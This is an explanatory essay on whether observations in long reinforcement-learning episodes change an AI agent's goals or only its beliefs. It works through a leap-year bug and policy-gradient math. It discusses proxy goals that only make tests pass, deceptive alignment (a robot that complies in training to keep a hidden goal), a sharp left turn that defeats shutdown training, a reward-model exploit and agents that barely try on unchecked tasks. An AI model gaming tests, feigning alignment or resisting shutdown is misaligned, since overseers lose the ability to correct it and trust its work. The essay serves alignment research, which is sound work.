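# Whether Observations in Long Episodes Shape an AI Agent's Goals or Only Its World Model

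## What a long episode contains, and how a belief differs from a goal

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly acting and reading the results. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers increasingly train these models by letting them attempt long tasks, such as repairing software, and rewarding the attempts that succeed. In one attempt, or episode, the agent may read thousands of lines of test results, error messages and file contents, while the reward may be a single number at the end. It is an open question whether all that reading changes the agent's goals or only its beliefs about the world in which it pursues goals that come from elsewhere. The difference matters for safety because better information can correct a mistaken belief, but it makes an agent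 with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing that goal.

### One bug, from instruction to reward

Suppose a company's program calculates payment dates for loans and bonds, and a user notices that payments due on the 29th of each month go wrong in leap years. A coding agent is instructed to find and fix the fault. It first runs the program's tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write alongside their code. The environment, here a computer with the program on it, returns an observation: 41 tests passed and one failed, because the program gave 1 March 2024 instead of 29 February. The agent assumes the fault is in schedule.py, the file that steps from one payment to the next, and rewrites a line there. It reruns the tests and gets the same failure. It then prints the values that schedule.py uses and finds that a function in another file, dates.py, returned 28 as the length of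 February 2024. The agent opens dates.py, sees that the function returns 28 for every February, and changes it to return 29 whenever the year is divisible by four. All 42 tests pass. The agent submits its work, and a grader runs the tests once more. The episode, meaning the complete attempt from instruction to result, earns a reward of 1. It would have earned 0 if any test had failed.

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write an episode in general form as a sequence

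$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$$

Here $o_0$ is the instruction, each $a_t$ is one complete output of the agent (a command, an edit, the final answer), and each later $o_t$ is what the environment returned. The history $h_t$ is everything up to turn $t$. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the trained model, viewed as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability based on that history. The model's weights, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. Observations are part of $h_t$, so they can affect every later action, but the environment produces them and the policy only takes them as input.

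In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actions in the better attempts more probable. Ren and colleagues define the objective as the average final reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$. The last token of the last action receives $R(\tau)$, and every earlier token receives zero. Researchers call this a sparse reward.

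Long tasks tend to have sparse rewards because a grader can reward only what it can check. A finished patch (a set of changes to a program) passes the tests or fails them. Nobody has an equally easy way to check the agent's decision to open schedule.py first, which was a sensible guess that turned out to be wrong. Another language model could grade the steps, but it can make mistakes. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, described one attempt to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The answers turned into strings like "dhdhdhdh", and the judging model suddenly gave them perfect scores.

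So developers often fall back on the final score, which is coarse. Karpathy calls learning from such a signal "sucking supervision through a straw". Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, point out that a coding agent that reproduced the bug and located the responsible module but failed to finish can get the same zero as one that browsed unrelated files. A successful score can also be hard to interpret. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, print parts of a real episode in which an agent had to start a virtual machine and make its login prompt reachable. The agent tried twelve launch commands, varying the memory and other settings, and inspected the disk image before a thirteenth command worked. It was still waiting for the machine to boot when its 900 seconds ran out. The grader found the login prompt reachable and gave the whole episode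 1.0, including the failed commands.

### Thousands of tokens against one bit

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys work on credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions in an episode led to the reward. The agent episodes in the survey run from 10 to more than 100 turns and often from 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens; one software-repair setup averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The share of observations will vary with the task. In the 50,000 terminal episodes that Zhang, Makhija and colleagues used, observations made up about 45% of 0.71 billion tokens, or roughly 6,400 of 14,000 tokens per episode. Those episodes were recordings of another model, which the team trained its own models to imitate. The team then used reinforcement learning on 2,392 other tasks, where each attempt received only a pass or a fail.

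*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, measures the contrast in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, when the agent succeeds about half the time, and less when the result is more predictable. A token of ordinary text offers a model up to 16 bits early in training and perhaps 3 late in training. At 3 bits a token, the 6,400 observation tokens would hold about 19,000 bits, though the true figure may be much lower because terminal output is probably more repetitive than ordinary prose. According to the essay, such figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn far less.

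Observations contain more bits than the reward, but they don't necessarily shape the model more. Nearly all of the observation bits are about how files, programs and commands behave, while the reward bit is about whether the grader accepts the result. In ordinary training, a loss mask also keeps observations out of the text that the model learns to produce.

### What a belief predicts and what a goal predicts

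People usually explain an action by citing both a belief and a desire. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and hears that she will be at a party this evening, so he will probably stay away. If he wanted to see her, the same news would probably lead him to go, so the news alone isn't enough to predict what he will do.

The bug episode has the same structure. When the agent saw the number 28, it corrected its belief about where the fault lay, so it edited dates.py, having first tried schedule.py. Its method changed, but it was still working towards the same outcome. A change of goal would have changed that outcome without changing what the agent believed about the facts.

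A goal is the outcome that an agent's choices favour across situations, including situations it never met in training. This is close to the theory of desire that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes as the most widely held, on which to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will probably bring it about. The definition includes belief because otherwise any disposition to bring something about would count as a desire, and a woman who stutters would desire to stutter. A coding agent can have tics too, such as rerunning the tests after every edit. If it keeps doing this after learning that the test command is broken, it has a habit, but if it looks for another way to check its work, it has something more like a goal.

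Even the improved theory has critics. The philosopher Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nerves dispose him to serve that way even though he doesn't want to double-fault. Other philosophers tie desire to pleasure, or to a sense that the thing desired is good. The action-based account seems sufficient for predicting what a program will do, and it does not imply that the program feels anything.

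Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, accepts that calculators and compilers have no goals of their own, only operators who do, but argues that talk of goals is increasingly useful for describing and predicting agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, for example, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine uses a delivery drone to distinguish goals from beliefs. The same drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. If a pizza drone's map mislabels a highway as the delivery address, the drone will set the pizza down in traffic even though its goal is friendly.

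Beliefs can also be defined without access to an agent's inner life. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a definition from Ward and colleagues, in which an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it observed the claim to be true, and would act differently if it observed the claim to be false. In this sense, the coding agent believed that the fault was in schedule.py, since it edited that file and looked elsewhere once it saw evidence against that claim.

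An agent's world model consists of its beliefs about what its environment is like and how that environment responds to actions. The term is used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses ranging from video generators to learned simulators, and adds that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) gives the most useful description for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. It says that competent behaviour needs an internal belief over the states the environment might be in, and a mechanism that updates this belief as observations arrive. The coding agent never sees the whole program, only the files it has opened and the output it has read.

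Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define both notions mathematically. A world model is an estimate $\hat P(s' \mid s, a)$, accurate to within some error, of the probability that action $a$ moves the environment from state $s$ to state $s'$. A basic goal is a set of states to reach, with a time condition such as "next" or "eventually". The policy takes the goal $\psi$ as a separate input, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t; \psi)$, so an agent can switch goals while $\hat P$ stays the same. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Conversely, someone who knows an agent's policy and world model can try to infer its goal.

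A language-model agent differs from this simple picture in that its instruction is just more text in the history. The agent's choices may or may not favour the outcome that the instruction describes.

### Two goals behind one patch

The line the agent wrote in dates.py is wrong. Years divisible by four are leap years, except that century years must also be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 2100 will not be. Some bonds run for a hundred years, so the program will eventually call the repaired function for February 2100, and it will return 29 days instead of 28. None of the 42 tests contains a date after 2030.

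Suppose one agent's goal is "make the program correct" and another's is "make the tests pass". Both hold the same true beliefs: February 2100 has 28 days, the function returns 29 for it, the tests contain no such date, and the grader runs only those tests. The first agent adds the century rule, while the second has no reason to change the function again. Both patches earn a reward of 1, so "make the tests pass" is a proxy goal, one that earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but leads to different behavior elsewhere. Real graders also leave gaps of this kind. Yao and colleagues cite studies that found both false passes and false failures in test-based grading of software agents, and others that found a gap between the reward and what the user intended.

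The trouble starts when somebody has only the patch and wants to know which agent wrote it.

| | Agent knows the century rule | Agent believes every fourth year is a leap year |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: make the program correct | Adds the century rule | Stops, believing the program correct |
| Goal: make the tests pass | Stops, because the tests pass | Stops, because the tests pass |

Three of the four agents hand in the same faulty patch, so an observer cannot tell from the patch whether an agent was ignorant or indifferent. In the bottom row, the belief about leap years does not affect what the agent does, so under Ward and colleagues' definition an observer cannot identify that belief from behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the general problem. Observers of animals can more or less take drives such as feeding and fleeing for granted and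 infer beliefs from actions, but observers of language models are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs.

One way to separate beliefs from goals is to hold beliefs fixed. If the instruction includes the century rule, ignorance no longer explains its omission, and an agent that still omits it looks more like one whose goal is to pass tests. However, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which placed agents in a small grid world, found that task-relevant information could remain available inside the model even when it behaved poorly. Changes in the correctness of the model's explicit beliefs explained only a small fraction of the occasions on which it revised its action. An agent might therefore have access to the century rule and have the right goal, yet fail to act on either. A single omission is therefore weak evidence, and a goal can be inferred, if at all, only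 from a pattern of behaviour over many situations.

### Three claims about what observations do

The statement that observations shape an agent can mean three different things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

One meaning is that observations change the agent's conduct during the episode. Hardly anyone would dispute this, since the 28 on the screen sent the coding agent to a different file. A measurement in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) also suggests it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed 88.7% of a large set of terminal tasks, and 95.4% when its prompt also told it to inspect the environment thoroughly before changing anything. Some of the gain may come from the model taking more care in general. None of it can come from a lasting change in knowledge or goals, because the weights were the same in both runs.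 Karpathy, in the conversation with Patel, compares the text in front of a model to working memory, and what training leaves in the weights to "a hazy recollection" of something read a year ago.

Observations may also change what the agent knows after training. An agent trained on thousands of software repairs might suspect the helper function first when a date comes out wrong, before reading any output. The same paper reports a result of roughly this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 recorded a new set of episodes under the instructions to inspect first, and a smaller model trained on them scored 19.5%, compared with 15.4% after training on episodes recorded without those instructions. The smaller model had evidently learned something useful from the episodes with more inspection. We can't tell from the score whether it learned facts about terminals or the habit of looking before editing, but neither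 is a goal.

The most contentious claim is that observations change which outcome the agent's choices favour after training. Testing it would require two copies of a model that get the same tasks and rewards and differ only in the observations they read or learn from. The experimenters would then give both copies programs like the one with the leap-year fault, where the correct fix differs from the fix that passes the tests, make sure both copies know the relevant facts, and see whether they choose different fixes. A higher pass rate in one copy would not show that its goal had changed, because an agent with either goal gets better at passing tests as its beliefs improve.

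## The argument that experience corrects beliefs but leaves goals open

Some AI safety researchers think they can predict the result of such an experiment. They argue that the world corrects an agent's wrong beliefs but not its wrong goals. If so, a long stream of observations would leave an agent better informed, but its goals would stay as the reward happened to shape them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known version in *AGI Ruin* (2022), as point 21 in his list of reasons for expecting highly capable AI to kill everyone.

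### Wrong predictions and wrong goals

Yudkowsky starts from questions that have one right answer or a narrow range of right answers: what the environment is like, how to find out, and what effects actions would have. An agent that gets these wrong makes wrong predictions, and, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "reality hits back". In the leap-year episode, the agent expected its edit to schedule.py to make the failing test pass, but the test failed again.

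He then extends the point from single beliefs to the way an agent forms them. A model that reasons badly about evidence will mispredict in many places. Gradient descent, the procedure that changes a model's weights in small steps to reduce a measured error (the loss), will push against the fault in all of them. For a model that learns by predicting its observations, the loss on each one is

$$-\log_2 \hat P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

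where $\hat P$ is the probability the model gave to what actually appeared. Suppose two models predict the result of rerunning the tests after that first edit. A model that gave 10% to a second failure incurs a loss of 3.3 bits, and a model that gave it 90% incurs 0.15 bits. The losses differ because the beliefs differ, whatever either model is trying to achieve.

Yudkowsky sees no such pressure on goals. Many different goals are coherent, in the sense that an agent could think its goal over and find no reason to give it up. And the world doesn't push back against a goal that fits the training cases but leads to bad conduct on a wider range of cases. "Make the tests pass" can be such a goal. Write $\pi_1$ for the policy of an agent that wants a correct program and $\pi_2$ for the policy of one that wants passing tests, and suppose that the two never act differently during training. Then

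$$\pi_1(a \mid h) = \pi_2(a \mid h) \text{ for every } h \text{ reached in training} \;\Rightarrow\; J(\pi_1) = J(\pi_2)$$

where $J$ is the average reward, as before. Each history $h$ may run to half a million tokens and include a full account of the calendar, and the reward still can't favour one agent over the other. Training might favour one for some other reason, such as the goals the model had at the outset.

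Yudkowsky concludes that capabilities generalize further than alignment. That is, in situations unlike those in training, an agent's abilities hold up better than the match between its goals and the ones its developers intended. He adds that effective thinking has a relatively simple core, which training tends to find, and that wanting what the developers want has no such core. Developers also lack a dependable signal of alignment to train on, since an agent can earn a high rating by deceiving the person rating it.

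The argument's claim about beliefs needs some qualification. Experience corrects a prediction only if something checks it. An agent that believes every fourth year is a leap year will keep that belief through any amount of training on dates between 1901 and 2029. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) points out that two neural networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so generalize differently. This applies to knowledge as much as to goals. Agents are also usually trained with a loss mask that removes the predictive loss on observations. The correction of beliefs then comes from the model's earlier training on text, from what the agent reads during the episode, and from the reward it loses through mistakes.

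Later observations still bear differently on the agent's beliefs and its goals. When it sees a schedule with a payment on 29 February 2100, and a calendar without that date, it has a reason to revise its belief whether it wants correct programs, passing tests or almost anything else, because false beliefs about dates get in the way of all of these. The same observation gives it no reason to change what it wants.

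### Capabilities that outrun alignment

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, illustrates the same idea by comparing good thinking to a well that pulls systems in. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so a system that improves enough in any environment moves towards good thinking. But these lessons leave open what the system is optimizing for, and no similarly strong pull moves that towards what its developers want.

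Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, which trains its AI systems in many video games and simulations to pursue objectives that the operators describe in English. To teach the systems to accept shutdown, the company trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game. To teach them to avoid large side effects, it trains them not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. The systems also answer questions about moral dilemmas well, and OpenMind decides that alignment was easy. Then one system's abilities leap far beyond its training, which Soares calls a "sharp left turn". Its training not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely still works, because wishful thinking makes any goal harder to achieve. Its training to accept shutdown stops working, because an agent can't pursue any goal while it is switched off.

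This is a story about a hypothetical company, and Soares says he is summarizing his position more than arguing for it. He concedes that the position is awkward to test. He doesn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence either way, and he expects current sceptics to stay sceptical until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that seeing systems pass certain thresholds of capability without any sharp turn might too.

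*My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) argues against the leap. It predicts that future advances will resemble past ones, which raised ordinary engineering problems but did not make existing alignment techniques useless. The disagreement is about the pace of change. If abilities grow gradually, developers can keep scoring an agent's choices in each new kind of situation as it arises, so its goal is less likely to drift unnoticed.

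Yudkowsky and Soares both cite evolution as evidence. Natural selection optimized our ancestors only for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at passing on genes, including through relatives. Humans became able to land on the Moon and now understand genetic fitness, but they also invented condoms, and few of them want genetic fitness for its own sake. Sceptics answer that selection could only act through drives such as hunger, sex, status and care for children, and that people still follow those drives fairly closely. How badly evolution failed to instil its target depends on how one describes that target, so the case is weaker evidence than it first looks.

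Evolution also differs from machine learning in what the learner can observe. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) points out that early humans could not have inferred from their senses that DNA existed, or how their actions affected their genetic fitness. To want fitness, they would have needed an inborn model of it. A child would then have had to work out that it should avoid stubbing its toe because the injury might slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Wanting to avoid pain took far less computation. Unlike early humans' senses, a language model's inputs can contain a lot of information about what its trainers want.

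### Two ways for an agent to take in its training objective

That difference leads to a distinction, which Hubinger and colleagues credit to Paul Christiano, between two ways an agent can take in the training objective. In internalization, training adjusts the agent's own goal until it matches the objective. In modeling, the objective becomes part of what the agent knows about the world, while its goal may remain something else. The coding agent that wants passing tests may know that the company wants correct dates, in which case it has modeled the company's aim without internalizing it.

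The paper connects the distinction to how information reaches the agent. The optimizer, the training procedure that changes the weights, can build the objective into the agent's goal. The agent can also learn about the objective from its inputs as it works. In the paper's example, developers give an agent that forecasts technology stocks data on current AI technology to improve its forecasts. From the same data, the agent may work out what kind of system it is and how people train such systems. This information updates the agent's picture of the world, as price data does, but doesn't change its goal.

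A change in the weights does not prove internalization because, as Hubinger and colleagues note, the optimizer can also add knowledge without changing the goal, for instance by teaching the agent which tasks to expect. An agent that learns through its weights to expect calendar bugs in calendar programs has learned something about its training, but is no closer to caring about calendars. Reading alone seems sufficient only for modeling, unless the agent's goal already refers to what it is reading about.

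### Where training could end

If enough varied training makes an agent behave exactly as the training objective requires, the agent must have learned the objective somehow. Hubinger and colleagues describe three possible end states.

An agent may have an *internalized goal*, meaning that training has made it want the objective itself. If the objective was "programs that follow the true calendar", the agent adds the century rule because it wants the calendar to be right. Such an agent has no incentive to change its goal when it learns more about what the trainers had in mind. If it reads that a client's contracts deliberately count every fourth year as a leap year, it may well add the century rule anyway.

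The agent may instead have a goal that refers to something in its world model. It wants whatever the client wants, or whatever the training objective turns out to be, and uses its beliefs to work out what that is. This agent reads the same contracts and leaves 29 February 2100 in place. Hubinger and colleagues call this corrigible alignment, but note that the agent defers to the objective actually used in training, which may not be what the programmers intended.

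In the remaining end state, the agent knows the training objective but doesn't share it, and satisfies it as a means to some other end. The paper's example is a robot on a three-by-three grid that is trained to reach corner A but wants to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the robot only after each of the first two. If the robot goes to B immediately, training changes its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, training leaves its goal unchanged, and it can go to B in the remaining three episodes. The paper assumes that the robot knows all of this. It calls the behaviour deceptive alignment and argues that it requires a goal that extends beyond the next change to the weights, some knowledge of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end.

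The coding agent that wants the tests to pass doesn't meet those conditions. Its goal ends with the episode, and it has nothing to hide from a grader that runs only the tests. It knows that the company wants correct dates, but that knowledge doesn't affect its behavior.

Observations affect how likely each end state is, though the arguments here are speculative, as their authors acknowledge. An agent with an internalized goal has to store a complete description of the objective in its weights. An agent in either of the other states can look up part of that description in its surroundings, so its weights can be simpler, and training may prefer simpler solutions. Looking things up takes time, though, so a limit on computation would favour the internalized goal. Speed of learning may also matter. Gradient descent makes a small change after each mistake, while an agent with long episodes, especially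 one whose memory lasts between them, might infer the objective sooner than training could instil it. Once the agent has inferred the objective, the training pressure on its goal may weaken.

An experimenter could separate some of these states by including the reward rule in the agent's observations during training and changing the rule afterwards. An agent with an internalized goal should keep pursuing the old rule, while one whose goal points to its world model should follow the new one. But an agent that knows the objective without sharing it might also follow the new rule, as long as it expects to benefit from complying. The test would therefore show whether the agent's behavior follows its observations, but not why.

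### Trainers can hit back too

An obvious reply to Yudkowsky is that training can penalize wrong choices just as it penalizes wrong predictions. Facts affect a model's weights only indirectly, when a loss function compares the model's predictions with data and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the error. If trainers fill half of the data with examples of good and bad conduct, gradient descent will push against bad conduct in the same way. This correction can also become finer over time, as it does with facts. A model that applies "never lie" too rigidly will be penalized on the exceptions and learn them.

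This seems right about the mechanism. Gradient descent does not act only on factual beliefs, and trainers can correct conduct quite firmly in situations they can check. The dispute is about whether such a correction changes an agent's goals or only its beliefs. Suppose the company adds a forty-third test, for February 2100. The agent that wants a correct program would have added the century rule anyway, and the agent that wants passing tests now adds it too. Both earn a reward of 1, so the new test corrects the date handling without distinguishing the goals, and the agents will again behave differently on whatever the forty-three tests omit. If the second agent had failed the test during training, the lost reward might have changed its goal, or it might have taught the agent to look up what the tests cover.

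Defenders of the original argument add that learning one skill tends to help with related ones, as when getting better at one video game helps with others, but having half of the intended goal doesn't lead an AI to acquire the other half. If developers want an AI that makes diamonds and training gives it a liking for carbon, its experience of the world won't make it want diamonds.

The supply of corrections is also uneven, as *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026) argues. This essay from Goodfire AI, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, notes that training environments are never quite what their designers think, because labels contain errors and software has bugs. Capabilities improve anyway, because almost any environment rewards being smarter. If engineers meant to train a model on weather records and accidentally gave it the Spanish Wikipedia,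 it would recite weather records badly but might still learn something. Even a model that learns to cheat its grader may need ingenuity to do so.

Errors of this kind do more damage to goals. If human raters reward agreeableness slightly more than sincerity, the model that scores best is agreeable. An AI with something like human empathy might be distracted by doubts about whether solving ten million calculus problems is worthwhile, and would score lower than a more focused AI with a stranger goal. So trainers can select for the wrong goal even on the cases they check. According to the essay, the problem will probably get worse as long, open-ended episodes make up more of training, because engineers find it harder to foresee which goals will score best when the agent can act in so many ways.

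These are thought experiments, and the essay doesn't measure how often such cases occur. But the reply that loss functions hit back assumes that someone can write a loss that penalizes the choices it should, and long episodes make that harder. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* says the remaining difficulty is ensuring that models behave well "for the right reasons", so that people can trust them in situations people can't check. It also says that people can still understand what current models do by reviewing their work directly, sometimes with help from other models when the transcripts get long.

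### Is judging easier than doing?

Other critics reach the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky and expect alignment to generalize further than capabilities. People usually find it easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. Most people firmly oppose making a super-plague but have no idea how to do it. Checking a proof is easier than finding it, and children know what they want well before they can get it. The same seems to hold in machine learning, where developers often build a reward model (a network that scores another model's outputs) by adding a small component to an existing large language model. Human writing is full of discussion about what is good and bad, so a model may gain a decent understanding of human values while learning everything else. A judge can also easily be cautious by rejecting whatever seems doubtful, while an agent has to act on its uncertainty in just the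 right way.

This point has a lot of merit. It makes it seem unlikely that a very capable AI would misunderstand what people want, which is an old worry. But understanding what people want is part of an AI's world model, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't base their case on AI failing to understand. The coding agent that wants passing tests can judge its own patch correctly. If someone asked it whether the function was right for 2100, it could say no, but that judgment doesn't determine its choices.

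A better version of the reply is that training can use the judgment the model already has. If the model knows what people want, training only has to connect that knowledge to its choices, which could take far less data than teaching the knowledge from nothing. The result would be the goal that points to the world model. A May 2026 entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* offers some support. Anthropic's researchers trained models to understand their model spec, a document that sets out how a developer wants its models to behave, and found that this improved how the models generalized from later alignment training. The knowledge seems to have affected what the later training instilled, but the method still included that training.

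Judging may also get harder when an agent is trying to please the judge. A reward model that works well on ordinary outputs can misjudge others, and an agent that trains against it for long enough may find those errors. Even people who hold the optimistic view accept that this can happen, particularly when the agent is much more powerful than the reward model.

### What reward instils

Another objection is to the premise that a loss function expresses a goal for the agent to absorb. On this view, reward is a tool for changing how an agent thinks. A dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may give it a treat when it first lifts its front paws, and the treat helps even though it doesn't describe her aim. An AI that valued its own reward above everything else would be a disaster, so developers shouldn't want it to internalize the reward. They should ask which patterns of thought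 the reward strengthens.

People who hold this view also think that training a network is less like evolution than like a single human life, in which a brain learns from its own rewards and comes to care about particular people and things. That has happened billions of times, so there is much more to learn from it than from evolution.

The objection undermines some of Yudkowsky's supporting premises. It removes the expectation that an agent should end up wanting exactly what the loss measures, and it weakens the evidence from evolution. But it doesn't change the equation above. If two patterns of thought lead to the same actions throughout training, they receive the same reward. The objectors' ground for optimism has a similar weakness. They suggest that an agent that comes to care about bananas early on will try to steer its later training so that it keeps caring about them. But an agent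 that cares about fruit in general and only pretends to care about bananas would do the same.

### Errors an agent can find for itself

The optimists and pessimists may partly be describing different situations. When a person reviews each step, their preferences can keep up with what the AI discovers. An agent that works alone proposes ideas, tests them and builds on the ones that work, which opens up options nobody considered during training. It learns that an idea is wrong when code crashes or a proof fails to check, but it gets no feedback on whether it should want the new options. Optimists expect a helpful agent to stay helpful in these new situations, while pessimists ask how anyone knows that it will. Long episodes move an agent towards working without review. An agent that takes 64 turns to repair software can correct its picture of the program dozens of times before it gets a single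 score.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* gives two examples. In the first, flawed data has taught a model that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with 2. The model later uses such an answer in a program that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm, and the simulation goes wrong. The model traces the error to the logarithm and stops trusting its hunch, without any help from its trainers. In the second, flawed data has taught a model to value both seeming nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice the desire for dependence in its own behaviour, but no simulation fails because of it. If the model considers whether to keep that desire, it decides based on its current desires. It might drop the desire for dependence, drop the niceness, or blend the two into something new.

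A model whose goal was to have the values its trainers intended would treat the discovery as an error and try to fix it. The essay grants this, but replies that trainers would first have to instil that goal cleanly enough for it to override the others. This is a fair point, but it means the important case is a goal that points to the world model, because reading alone could then improve what the agent aims at.

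### When an observation can correct a goal

In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants the lamp lit will both press as often as they can. Because the reward comes only after the delay, an agent can learn from its observations that the reward depends on the lamp and not on the press. If it wanted to press the button before learning this, it still will afterward. For the two goals to lead to different behavior and rewards, somebody would have to disconnect the button in some episodes, give the agent another way to light the lamp, and reward only the light.

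Observations therefore correct predictions on their own, but they correct goals only if something scores the choices that follow. The scorer can be a grader, a person, a second model, or the agent itself if its goal is to do what it learns that people want. The score must also depend on a choice that agents with the rival goals would make differently. Suppose a bondholder complains about a payment dated 29 February 2100, a date that doesn't exist. Any capable agent that reads the complaint can learn that the date function is wrong. An agent that aims to do what the client wants will repair it, but one that aims to pass tests has no reason to unless the complaint affects a score.

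*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes what may be an everyday case. It reports that AIs often seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, mainly conceptual work and writing, where a program can't grade the result. This is what one would expect if training shapes effort only on work that gets scored. But the report is one person's impression, and a model that lacked the ability to do such work would look much the same from outside.

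## Observations as context: how reward reaches the policy

A score changes an agent's choices only through the training step that uses it to update the agent's weights. In reinforcement learning, a short derivation of that step shows where observations enter and where they drop out.

### The policy gradient of one episode

An episode alternates between what the agent did and what the environment returned, so its probability is a product of action terms and environment terms:

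$$p_\theta(\tau) = P(o_0)\,\prod_{t=0}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\,\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $P(o_0)$ is the probability of receiving the instruction $o_0$, and $P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$ is the probability that the environment returns the output $o_{t+1}$ after history $h_t$ and action $a_t$. In the leap-year episode, one action term is the probability that the agent edits schedule.py after seeing the failed test. The next environment term is the probability that the tests fail again, which is close to 1 because the edit didn't fix the fault. The weights $\theta$ appear only in the action terms, since changing the model doesn't change what a given command prints.

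Training tries to raise the average reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$. The reward of a given episode doesn't depend on the weights, so only $p_\theta(\tau)$ needs differentiating. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ then turns the result back into an average over episodes:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

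Taking the logarithm of the product gives a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log P(o_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

Any term without $\theta$ has a derivative of zero, so the instruction and all the observations vanish and leave the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

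Each $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ points in the direction that makes action $a_t$ more probable after history $h_t$, and the reward sets how far the weights move in that direction. An episode with reward 1 makes all of its actions more probable, and an episode with reward 0 leaves the weights unchanged.

Observations still affect the result. They determine which histories the agent reaches, and training can adjust an action only after histories that occurred. They are also part of $h_t$, so training makes an action more probable given the latest observation. After the successful leap-year episode, the model becomes more likely to open dates.py when it has seen a value of 28 for February 2024. The network computes that probability from the observation tokens, so the update also changes how it processes them, which can make the agent better at interpreting test reports. *T2SPO*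 (2026), which proposes a training method for agents, states that "environment observations only condition the policy".

No term in the formula compares an observation with the model's prediction, so this step lacks the direct pressure on wrong predictions that Yudkowsky describes. A model that gave the second test failure a 90% chance receives the same credit for the same actions as a model that gave it 10%.

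### The loss mask

The derivation takes for granted that someone knows which parts of an episode are actions. In a language model that takes some bookkeeping, because the training program receives the episode as one long row of tokens and the network gives a probability to every one of them, including the test results. Programmers therefore attach a list of ones and zeros to the row. If $y_i$ is the $i$-th token, $m_i$ its entry in the loss mask and $A_i$ the credit that the algorithm assigns to it, the update for one episode is proportional to

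$$\sum_i m_i\,A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) assigns a mask value of 1 to the agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and 0 to tool results and retrieved passages. The value depends on who wrote a token, regardless of its content. *R-Search* (2025) trains a model to search for documents and then write out the evidence it found in them. The mask covers the documents but not the written evidence, so the same sentence can count as an observation when the search engine returns it and as an action when the model repeats it.

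If a programmer forgets the mask, the update raises the probability the model gives to the output it received in a successful episode, and lowers it in an episode with negative credit. A failed attempt at the leap-year bug might include the line showing that the function returned 28. The update would make the model less likely to expect that line, even though the function really did return 28. Reward would then be changing the model's predictions about the environment, whether or not those predictions were accurate. Verma describes the mistake as training the model to predict the search engine's output as if the model had chosen it.

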